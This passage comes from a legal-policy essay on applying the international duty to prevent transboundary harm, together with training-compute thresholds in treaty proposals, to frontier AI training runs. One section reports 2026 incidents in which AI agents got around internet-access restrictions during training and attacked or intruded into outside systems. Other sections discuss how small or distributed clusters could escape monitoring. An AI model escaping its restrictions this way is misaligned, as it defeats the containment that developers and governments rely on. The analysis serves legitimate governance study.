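Under the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a government must require prior authorisation for any activity that carries the relevant risk. It must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If the assessment shows a risk, the government must notify the states likely to be affected, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for their response before deciding. If any of them asks for consultations,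 the governments must look for preventive measures that balance their interests fairly. If the talks fail, the first government may still authorise the activity, though it must take the others' interests into account.

Prior authorisation alone would go well beyond the American state laws. The articles would also apply to a run already under way if new knowledge showed it to be dangerous. A major change to an activity needs new authorisation, and the Commission gave the large-scale use of new technology as an example. A round of reinforcement learning that greatly improved a model's hacking skills might therefore count as a major change.

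A state that has not been notified can request notification if it has reasonable grounds to believe it is at risk and explains them in a documented request. The other government must then notify it or give documented reasons for refusing, and must consult if those reasons don't satisfy the requesting state. During the consultations, the other government must, if asked, take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable time. This would be the most useful provision for a country that suspected its neighbour of a secret training run.

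The exception for secrets weakens all of this. A government may withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. Most of what a neighbour would want to know about a frontier run, such as the training methods and the model's cyber abilities, arguably qualifies. A defence ministry would probably argue that its run's existence does too.

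The timetable suits dams and factories better than training runs. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100 chips complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so the waiting period could last six times as long as the run. Governments would have to agree on a much shorter waiting period, or notify each other about a developer's programme rather than each run.

Under this criterion, other states have a claim to be informed and consulted, but they have no veto. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) is explicit that they have none. Pemmaraju had steered the articles to completion as the Commission's special rapporteur.

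The main duty falls on the host state, because the Commission gave priority to territory where two states have competing jurisdiction. If an American company trained a model in a small Gulf state, the Gulf government would have to assess a model that the US government probably knew more about. Pemmaraju recounts that developing countries raised a similar objection during the drafting, with the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal, India, in mind. A company based in the United States controlled the plant there. The Commission responded by expecting less of governments with fewer resources, while requiring some vigilance from all of them. The home state may also have duties, because the articles cover activities under a state's jurisdiction outside its territory.

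It is also unclear whom to notify. Canada had one neighbour to think about, whereas an escaped frontier model could affect nearly every country, and no government can hold separate talks with all the others. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) calls for a state whose activities put the high seas or the shared atmosphere at risk to notify all other states, if necessary through an international organisation. The resolution covers only the environment, and the Institute is a learned society without power to make law, but the same arrangement could work for AI.

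### How much of this is binding

A reluctant government can reply that the 2001 articles are only a draft. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them, according to Pemmaraju. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a web page last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The articles therefore do not by themselves bind any state to the six-month wait or the rule on suspension.

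The underlying duty has a firmer basis, because the International Court of Justice treats it as customary law. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, it held that general international law may now require an environmental assessment before an industrial project that could do significant harm across a border. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the Court added that due diligence sometimes also requires states to notify and consult each other, when a planned activity risks significant harm and they need to work out together how to prevent it. That opinion doesn't bind states either, but they would find it hard to argue that the Court had misstated customary law.

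But the judges were talking about the environment, and lawyers dispute whether states have a general duty to prevent harm in other areas. *Corfu Channel* is the best evidence that they do. The Commission's definition of harm also covers persons and property, and Foster sees due diligence becoming a standard that courts read widely into international law.

State practice on cyberattacks counts against a binding duty to prevent cross-border harm, at least for the countries that matter most. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts through computer networks, but presented this as a voluntary norm. France, Germany and the Netherlands have since said that a binding duty of due diligence applies in cyberspace. The United States, Britain and Israel have said they don't see enough state practice to establish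 one. A harmful AI agent would probably do much of its damage through networks, so the American position is a serious obstacle to applying the duty to AI. At present, the duty clearly covers environmental harm but only arguably covers the harms people fear from AI.

### Uncertain risk and the right to life

The duty applies only where the combined effect of probability and severity reaches a significant level. The Commission set this threshold so that the duty would not extend to "virtually any activity", anticipating the complaint that everything carries some tiny risk of catastrophe. Nobody can give a reliable probability that a particular run will end in disaster, and a government might conclude from this that it has nothing to assess.

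On uncertain risks, the Court adopted the international sea tribunal's view that a state fails its duty of due diligence if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". States must also seek the scientific information they need, so a government with frontier developers on its territory can't avoid the duty by declining to test their models. The position is weaker for AI than for climate change, where the judges demanded "stringent" care because they considered the risk "indisputably established". Researchers have reached no such agreement about AI.

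Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive a duty to regulate AI from the precautionary principle and the human right to life. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that this is now a general principle of international law and extends to any existential risk to humanity. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must regulate AI development to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though the probability is unknown. As evidence that the risk is credible, they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

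This argument has the advantage of not depending on environmental law. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires, and in 2025 the Court gave it a smaller role, as a guide to how much care due diligence requires. Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty protecting the right to life, and the United States has long maintained that the covenant doesn't apply abroad. Even if the argument succeeds, a state's duty to regulate its own developers doesn't give foreign governments a right to be told about a training run. That duty would support domestic laws like California's more directly than any international threshold.

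### Physical consequences

The 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission added this limit to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. The harm must follow from the physical quality of the activity, "not from an intervening policy decision".

People who want international oversight of frontier training fear what the finished model can do, such as break into a hospital's computers or explain how to make a pathogen. If a data centre's gas turbines sent fumes over a border, the case would resemble *Trail Smelter*, but hardly anyone wants oversight of training for that reason.

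The purpose of the limit to physical consequences is a more convincing reason to include harm by AI agents than the fact that computation and network traffic are physical processes. If that fact were enough, almost every export of information would count as a physical consequence, and the limit would exclude nothing. The Commission wanted to keep disputes about economic policy out of the articles, and an agent that cuts off a hospital's power has little in common with a rise in interest rates. A court could reasonably treat the loss of power as a physical consequence of failing to contain the agent. It would have more difficulty with a model that only gives advice, because a person has to act on the advice.

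The limit also keeps the criterion from covering too much. In the earlier example, the culture ministry's model harmed the neighbouring country, if at all, by spreading a hostile account of history. If that kind of harm met the criterion, governments could claim a say over each other's schoolbooks.

### Does training cause the harm?

Another objection is that the harm comes from deploying or misusing a model, not from training it. The Commission considered a similar question about stockpiled weapons. The articles cover the risk that a stockpile will explode by accident, but not the risk of war, because someone has to decide to use the weapons. By the same reasoning, the articles would cover an agent that escaped during training, but probably not a government that later used the model to attack its enemies. Harm caused by a thief who stole the weights is harder to classify, because theft depends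 on a human choice but is hardly a "policy decision".

A much older dispute suggests that the duty can sometimes extend to what other people do. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard in Birkenhead built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy. The ship left Britain unarmed in 1862, took on guns off the Azores and then captured or destroyed dozens of Union vessels. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in domestic affairs, while the United States argued that the care had to match the size of the danger. In 1872, the arbitrators largely accepted the American view and ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the damage done by this ship and others. According to the International Law Commission, they also criticised Britain for relying on the limits of its existing law instead of changing it.

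The *Alabama* case shows that a government can be at fault for failing to stop the making of something dangerous. The ship had hurt nobody when it left the shipyard, and other people did all the damage later. But the arbitrators were applying neutrality rules that the two countries had agreed in a treaty the year before, and Britain had also been warned who the customer was. A government that hosts a training run usually does not know who will misuse the model, if anyone does.

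Lawyers have had much the same argument about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues that the duty of prevention already limits the development of this technology, although nobody has deployed it yet. The duty could be read in three ways. On a strict reading, states may not deploy the technology as long as harm to other countries remains possible, and arguably may not develop it either. A more moderate reading allows development with safeguards such as prior assessment and transparency. The weakest reading lets states go ahead and deal with the side effects. Sulyok rejects the weakest reading because a duty to prevent applies to the risk of harm, not only to harm that has already happened.

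The strict reading demands too much of training runs. It would forbid almost all of them, because no developer can be certain that a frontier model will never harm anyone abroad. The moderate reading fits the 2001 articles, and the argument for assessment and notification needs it. However, geoengineering is an easier case, because spraying particles could change the weather in other countries even if everything went to plan, whereas a model that worked as intended might do no harm abroad. Sulyok also leaves open whether research requires as much care as deployment.

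She also concedes that no court has yet found a breach of the forward-looking duty where no harm had occurred. The International Court of Justice came close in 2015. Costa Rica had built a road along the San Juan River, on its border with Nicaragua, without first assessing the effects. Nicaragua failed to prove significant harm, but the court found that Costa Rica had broken general international law by omitting the assessment. A failure to assess can therefore be unlawful on its own, at least for the environment. If the duty to assess extends to AI, a government could break it before a training run had caused any harm.

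### The incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 make it harder to claim that a model is harmless until its release, though each supports only part of the argument. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics, the effects clearly crossed a border. But the case is evidence about training, rather than deployment, only if the agent was still being trained or tested and not in use by a customer.

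The incident of September 2026 did happen during training. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got around the restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run. But a few questions to a chatbot are not significant harm. The July attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out from a test environment, was more serious, but the direct victim was a company based in New York.

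None of the three incidents is a proven case of significant harm abroad from a run in progress. Even the Australian intrusion might not qualify, because the Commission required a real and measurable effect, and Australia would have to show more than that an agent had read some statistics. But the incidents matter more as evidence of risk, which is what the duty concerns. After 2026, a properly informed observer knows that an agent can get past its restrictions before release. If one does serious damage abroad during a later run, the host government will find it very hard to claim that the damage was unforeseeable.

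### How much of the harm would fall abroad

A rough calculation shows why foreign governments might not want to leave the matter to the home state. Suppose that a disaster harms people everywhere in proportion to population. Then:

share of the harm abroad = 1 − (home population ÷ world population)

The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 4%, so if a US training run caused harm spread evenly across the world's population, about 96% of it would fall on other countries. For China, with about 1.4 billion people, the figure is 83%. For a host state with 10 million people, it is 99.9%.

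Suppose also that a run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, of which about 40 would be in the United States and 960 elsewhere. An American government that considered only domestic deaths would count about a twenty-fifth of the expected loss, and would probably require much less caution than the full loss would justify. But most of the profits and any military advantage would stay in the United States.

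The assumption of proportional harm is crude. It may be roughly right for a pandemic, although countries with weak health systems would suffer more than their share. Damage from cyberattacks probably follows wealth more closely than population, and the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so perhaps three-quarters of that damage would fall abroad. An escaped agent might do most of its damage in its developer's country, where the developer's networks and customers are. Still, in many of these cases most of the harm would fall abroad. The calculation shows only that other countries would bear most of the risk of a worldwide disaster, with no say in whether to take it. It doesn't show that they would be better off without the run, because the benefits of a good model would spread abroad as well.

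### Why the criterion yields no number

The 96% figure can't serve as a threshold, because under the same assumption it applies to every American model, however small. Harm abroad can't serve as one on its own either. Tran's examples of cross-border AI harm include an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. If every harm of that kind counted, nearly all commercial AI would be an international concern.

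The word "significant" is supposed to exclude such cases, but the Commission left its meaning to be settled case by case. An activity with an even chance of killing 20 people abroad has the same expected toll, ten deaths, as one with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 100 million. The first clearly falls within the articles. The second would be disastrous, but the articles don't specify whether 1 in 10 million is a "low" probability or one that a government may ignore. The precautionary principle doesn't settle this either, since it allows action on weaker evidence without specifying how weak. Some governments have adopted numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, but they chose those numbers themselves rather than deducing them from the duty of prevention.

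The amount of care required also varies with the danger, the state of scientific knowledge and the government's resources, and it can rise over time. During the drafting, according to Pemmaraju, some lawyers wanted to make due diligence as specific as possible, while several states thought it could be defined precisely only for a particular activity. The Commission also decided against a list of hazardous activities, partly because fast-changing technology would soon make it outdated.

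Cross-border harm is still the best explanation of why another country should have any claim over a training run. The criterion applies whether a ministry or a company trains the model, and whether or not anyone intends to sell it. It even covers the defence ministry's secret run, if an agent could escape from it. But a government can't use the criterion alone to decide which runs to examine, because it would have to assess the harm from every computation in its data centres to find out which ones needed an assessment. The Commission expected governments to identify the dangerous activities on their territory, and let them specify those activities in treaties or in their own laws. For training runs, governments would need a test that a developer can apply before the run begins.

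## Training compute as the criterion

Training compute is the obvious candidate for such a test. A developer can compare the planned number of operations with a fixed threshold, without predicting what harm the finished model might do. Possible harm abroad would still be the reason for oversight, but the operation count would determine which runs are subject to it. The count may not identify the right runs, because compute is only an indirect sign of danger, and changes in training methods have made it a weaker one.

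### Two ways to count the operations

One way to estimate pre-training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this rule of thumb gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has almost exactly this many parameters and training tokens, and Meta puts its pre-training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

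The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 H100s take about 65 days to complete a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that regulators ask developers for both figures, because a large gap between them may indicate a false report.

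Both methods leave room for error. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations when only those 37 billion parameters are counted. Counting all 671 billion would make the estimate about eighteen times too high.

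The number of operations a developer can perform in a given time also depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but each operation is less precise. Erben and colleagues found no standard method for measuring compute across different designs and training techniques. Two governments that had agreed on a threshold of 10^26 operations could therefore still disagree about whether a particular run exceeded it, so a treaty would need an annex specifying how to count operations.

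### Why count operations at all

The technical case starts from scaling laws, the finding that models become predictably better at guessing the next token as developers spend more compute on pre-training. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models that show this trend clearly. But better guessing isn't a danger in itself. A government may worry about one particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, and they report that compute is an unreliable guide to performance on any single task, though it gives some guide to average performance across many.

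The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, would prefer to limit AI capabilities directly. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why it proposes limiting training compute instead. Nobody can establish what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. But a developer can calculate the compute in advance and is unlikely to exceed a threshold by accident.

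Compute is also a useful criterion in dealings between states because it comes from scarce, expensive chips, and an outsider can check how many ran and for how long without reading the training code or data. The exception for industrial secrets, which weakens the International Law Commission's rules on notification, would matter less because a government could tell its neighbours the size of a run and disclose little else.

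Erben and colleagues suggest that developers first notify a regulator when they commit the chips, typically three or four weeks before training begins. This is far less than the six months that the Commission's articles allow for a response. There would be no model to test at that stage, so other states would learn that a large training run was about to start, but not whether it was dangerous.

Compute also gives other governments some chance of noticing an undeclared run. A defence ministry secretly training a model at 10^27 FLOP would need about 320,000 H100s to finish in three months at 40% utilisation, and these would draw more than 300 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, think even 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. A satellite image would show the building, but not whether the chips inside were training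 a model or answering users' questions.

### The numbers in treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware under an international agreement. Four contain compute thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, and MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The other four focus on verification and do not specify a threshold.

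*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for the British AI summit of 2023, recommended a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, roughly the scale of the original ChatGPT. The ban would have exempted only a joint international project.

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, *Taking control* | 10^24 | A lower line, no figure | None given |
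| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 |

A limit on speed can constrain a developer long before a limit on total compute does. A facility at the *Narrow Path* ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s has the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, and at 40% utilisation it would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. At Aguirre's ceiling, the same run would take between nine and ten months.

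The thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of a thousand, although the proposals all aim to prevent AI that people cannot control. The same threshold can also have very different consequences. At 10^25, a European developer must assess and report risks, a developer under *A Narrow Path* would need a licence, and one under Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan would have to stop. A government that knew only a treaty's threshold would therefore know little about what it was being asked to give up.

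### How Scher and colleagues chose their lines

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses but explain each one. They set the ban at 10^24 because they expect models below that level not to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and because they want a margin for better algorithms. MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect one or two years after 2025. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a run of 10^24 would by then match a 2025 run of 3 to 9 × 10^24. That is about the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24), two of the stronger open models of 2025.

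The lower ban, at 10^23, covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24, and developers had published the weights of many. Governments cannot recall the published weights, but they may be able to prevent anyone from substantially improving those models.

A developer would have to declare any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and disclose its code and data. Koopmanschap and Barten class this band as monitoring, but the draft also requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors before training starts. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 because hobbyists would not reach it by accident and because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Monitoring these runs would also show inspectors how much algorithms were still improving despite the ban.

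Their fourth number, 16 H100-equivalents, is the largest group of chips that could remain outside monitored facilities. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any individual would spend. At half utilisation, with 16-bit numbers, its speed is:

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

An unmonitored cluster would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which halves the times to 7.3 days and two years. Their times are the relevant ones because the draft counts every 8-bit operation in full. At that speed, the cluster would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about ten weeks. Anyone with half a million dollars and a copy of an open model could therefore exceed that limit, and MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters this small.

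The draft treaty would also cover runs that hardly anyone considers dangerous. The culture ministry's language model, at 8.4 × 10^22, is more than eight times the monitoring threshold. Under general international law the ministry needs nobody's permission, but under the treaty it would need the consent of the United States and China. Small countries that want to build their own AI would find that hard to accept.

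MIRI defends its 10^24 threshold on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. The comparison is persuasive only to someone who already believes the cliff is there and may be near. MIRI itself thinks today's frontier models, which are far above its threshold, are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, so the evidence to date gives no particular reason to choose 10^24. The number reflects how much risk its proponents are willing to take, and a government with a different view of the risk could defend *A Narrow Path*'s 10^27 just as consistently.

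### Which existing models exceed the lines

DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, exceeds the two bans set at 10^24 but none of the others. The same is true of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The largest Llama 3.1 model also exceeds the ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and it would need a licence under the two most permissive plans. So would the handful of models that Crowell & Moring reports above 10^26 FLOP. It is not publicly known whether any model has passed 10^27 FLOP.

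There seems to be no reliable public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. Their developers do not publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders cannot use the formula. Erben and colleagues had the same problem with the reasoning models of 2025, for which only DeepSeek had shared details of its methods. Negotiators could therefore agree on a compute threshold without knowing which existing models it covered, unless the companies or their governments told them.

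### How small a run can other states detect?

A low compute threshold is useful only if someone can find those who exceed it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, by their large cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and an entire 100-chip installation fits into a 12-metre shipping container. In the test they rely on, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

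In three months at 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A run of 10^25 operations needs only about 3,200 chips for the same period, and a run of 10^24 needs about 320. Satellites are therefore a reasonable check on a threshold of 10^26, but a poor one on the bans at 10^24 or 10^25.

Chips can also be traced through their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They also acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But chips that a state deliberately hides will be harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000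 chips.

### Algorithmic progress

The best-known objection to a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A line that separates harmless from dangerous models today will therefore be too high later. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, the line loses a factor of ten in:

years = log 10 ÷ log *r*

If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of ten in about two years. If it is sixfold, the same fall takes about 15 months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold, and at the upper end a compute threshold would have to be lowered by a factor of ten in seven months to keep covering the same capability.

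Such a wide range makes planning hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* measures both how far the compute needed for a fixed ability falls and how much ability rises for a fixed amount of compute. Its data did not cover a wide enough range of model sizes to show whether progress is equally fast for small and large runs. A threshold of 10^22 may therefore become outdated faster or more slowly than one of 10^27.

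Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, on its own reduced the compute required about sevenfold. A treaty body tracking the average trend would have had no warning of this drop.

Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem for enforcing the limit than for setting it. At half utilisation and with 8-bit numbers, a cluster of 16 H100s performs about 1.2 × 10^23 operations in three months, an eighth of the 10^24 limit. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, in less than two years the same cluster could spend three months training a model as able as one that needs 10^24 operations today. At sixfold progress a year, it would take 14 months. Lowering the limit would then be pointless unless inspectors could find clusters that they cannot find now.

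A fixed compute threshold keeps its meaning only if algorithms do not improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods and allow monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. This demands much more of governments than limiting data centres does. They would have to control what some thousands or tens of thousands of researchers work on, and each government would need to believe that the others were doing the same. Scher and colleagues call the restriction controversial and say they are not excited about it.

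A milder reply is that a threshold need not represent a constant level of ability. Companies have tended to use the compute saved by better algorithms to train larger models, and Erben and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The most capable models have therefore usually been among the largest. A regulator that only wants to identify the leading developers can still find them by compute, even if an older ability comes to need much less of it. But this does not help a regulator find a small group that wants that older ability for an attack.

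### Post-training and borrowed ability

The rule of thumb covers pre-training, but an increasing share of a model's ability comes from post-training. DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute on post-training, mainly to improve its reasoning, according to Erben and colleagues. They add that they would probably not have predicted this shift a year earlier. A threshold that ignored post-training would miss some of the most useful and most worrying improvements.

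The simplest approach for legislators is to count all training compute. California's law adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. Erben and colleagues recommend including all computation that directly contributes to changes in the deployed model's parameters, with exceptions only on stated grounds. But reinforcement learning uses a great deal of computation on attempts that the scoring procedure discards, and it isn't obvious how many of these "directly contribute". If a rule leaves them out, a developer can move work into the excluded category.

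Counting everything also creates a problem for people who modify someone else's model. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)*. Counting the original training would put a student who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a large open model over 10^25, but excluding it would mean a state could change a frontier model considerably and report only a tiny run.

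Scher and colleagues' separate limit for post-training avoids this dilemma by capping the compute used to modify a model, regardless of how much was used to train it originally. It works better for big models than for small ones. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 1% of the training compute is 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit. For gpt-oss-120B, 1% is 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the limit, so typical fine-tuning would be monitored but not banned.

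In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, without copying any weights. The smaller model then performs much better than its own training compute suggests. A regulator could add some or all of the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total, which is feasible when one company owns both. But a developer who collects answers from a competitor's public service does not know how much compute went into the competitor's model, and the competitor may not know about the distillation.

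Distillation is also a problem for a ban. Under MIRI's plan, people could keep using models that existed before the treaty, some of which were trained with a hundred times the permitted compute. Developers could then use those models' answers to help build strong new models within the compute limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve distillation in the runs they monitored, but nobody would monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP.

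### Compute spent on answers

A developer can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and choose the best. Running a trained model is called inference. *Beyond Training (2026)* reviews the existing thresholds and finds that all depend on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

No plausible adjustment to a training threshold would fix this, because answering a question uses far less compute than training the model. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 400 billion parameters that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 8 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly one 450-millionth of the compute used to train it. A thousand times as much reasoning might produce a far better answer, but would still use a negligible amount of compute compared with the training run.

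Barnett's partial reply is that if a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, its user will need a large cluster, which would already be monitored under a treaty like MIRI's. The reply fails for a model that is dangerous with modest amounts of inference, because a frontier model that may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A training threshold therefore helps control which models are built, but does almost nothing to control how people use them.

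### Training spread over several sites

Researchers at large companies and in small groups are working on methods that let distant data centres train a model together with much less communication between chips. If they work well enough, a developer could stay below any limit on the size of a single facility. With no loss of efficiency, eight clusters of 16 H100s would together perform 10^24 operations in about three months.

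Training spread across several sites is easier to cover in law than to detect. The total number of operations doesn't depend on where the chips are, and the draft by Scher and colleagues treats chips as a single cluster if they work together over a network. Because such training might go unnoticed, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the problem to intelligence agencies. He thinks a competent adversary might be able to disguise the traffic, and smaller permitted clusters would mean more intrusive searches.

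Spread-out training also makes it harder to divide responsibility between states. Suppose a company splits a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations equally among data centres in four countries. Each country would host 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, and could truthfully report that no run of that size had taken place on its territory. Only the developer, and perhaps its home state, would know the total. An international rule would have to make the developer's home state report the run or require the host states to compare their figures.

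### The argument of *The Closing Window*

Barnett, a MIRI researcher who co-wrote the draft treaty, combines these problems into an argument about timing. He asks whether governments would still be able to stop frontier training if they later decided they had to, rather than asking them to stop it now.

He argues that a training threshold works only while two conditions hold. Advanced models must need large clusters that governments can monitor, and the models that people can train below the threshold must not be dangerous. Distributed training undermines the first condition, and algorithmic progress undermines both. He considers distributed training difficult to reverse. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people will still know a method once it has been published.

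Once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to control the much smaller clusters that can run it. Deleting the model would not reassure rivals, because ordinary training creates many copies and there is no way to prove that every one has been deleted. Barnett sees no clear point of no return that would warn governments in time. He therefore recommends cheap preparations, such as locating existing chips, developing ways to monitor their use and making companies report what their models can do.

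The preparations make sense even for a government that doubts the danger, because most of them cost little and would also support weaker rules. Barnett's claim that the window is closing depends more on the kind of rule. A ban fails if it misses one dangerous run, so every loss of accuracy matters, whereas under a duty to notify, other states can learn most of what they want to know even if some runs are missed. Barnett accepts that his measures are less useful to governments content with lower assurance. States have started to recognise modest claims to be informed and perhaps consulted. Regular revision could keep compute thresholds adequate for those claims, but the erosion of the thresholds may well make a worldwide ban unworkable.

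*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a harsher view from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her criticism applies more strongly to a number that legislators write into law and never revisit than to one that an authority can change.

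### Lowering the line or raising it

Governments would first have to agree on whether the threshold should rise or fall. If it represents a level of danger, it should fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 10^24 after two years. The rule would then cover many more developers, including universities and firms in countries that had no frontier runs when the treaty began.

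Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A regulator can examine only a limited number, and the current threshold includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Erben and colleagues also point out that an ability that was alarming when it first appeared may become manageable as societies adapt and improve their defences. For later changes, they suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or indexing it to stay at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

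Indexing the threshold to the largest training run spares negotiators from having to revise it, but the threshold can then drift far from any fixed level of danger. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, which is currently 10^26 FLOP, so it starts at 10^25. If frontier compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the threshold will reach about 2 × 10^26 after two years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a model just under the new threshold would be as capable as one that would have taken 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP at the start, 180 times the original threshold. A country that joined the treaty because it feared models above 10^25 would no longer be entitled to hear about far more capable models that fell below the new threshold.

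Tying an international threshold to the size of the largest training run has two further defects. It requires knowing about the largest run, but companies keep such details secret and a defence ministry would deny that its run existed. Each new largest run would also raise the threshold for everyone else, so a race between the United States and China would steadily reduce the share of training that other countries could ask about.

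A government could avoid some of this by using two thresholds, a rising one to decide which leading developers to examine closely and a falling one to require simple registration of runs that might reproduce abilities already known to be dangerous. But to set the falling threshold, an authority would need to know what developers can now achieve with a given number of operations, which it could learn only by testing models trained with less compute than the threshold as well as more.

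## Capability and risk as the criterion

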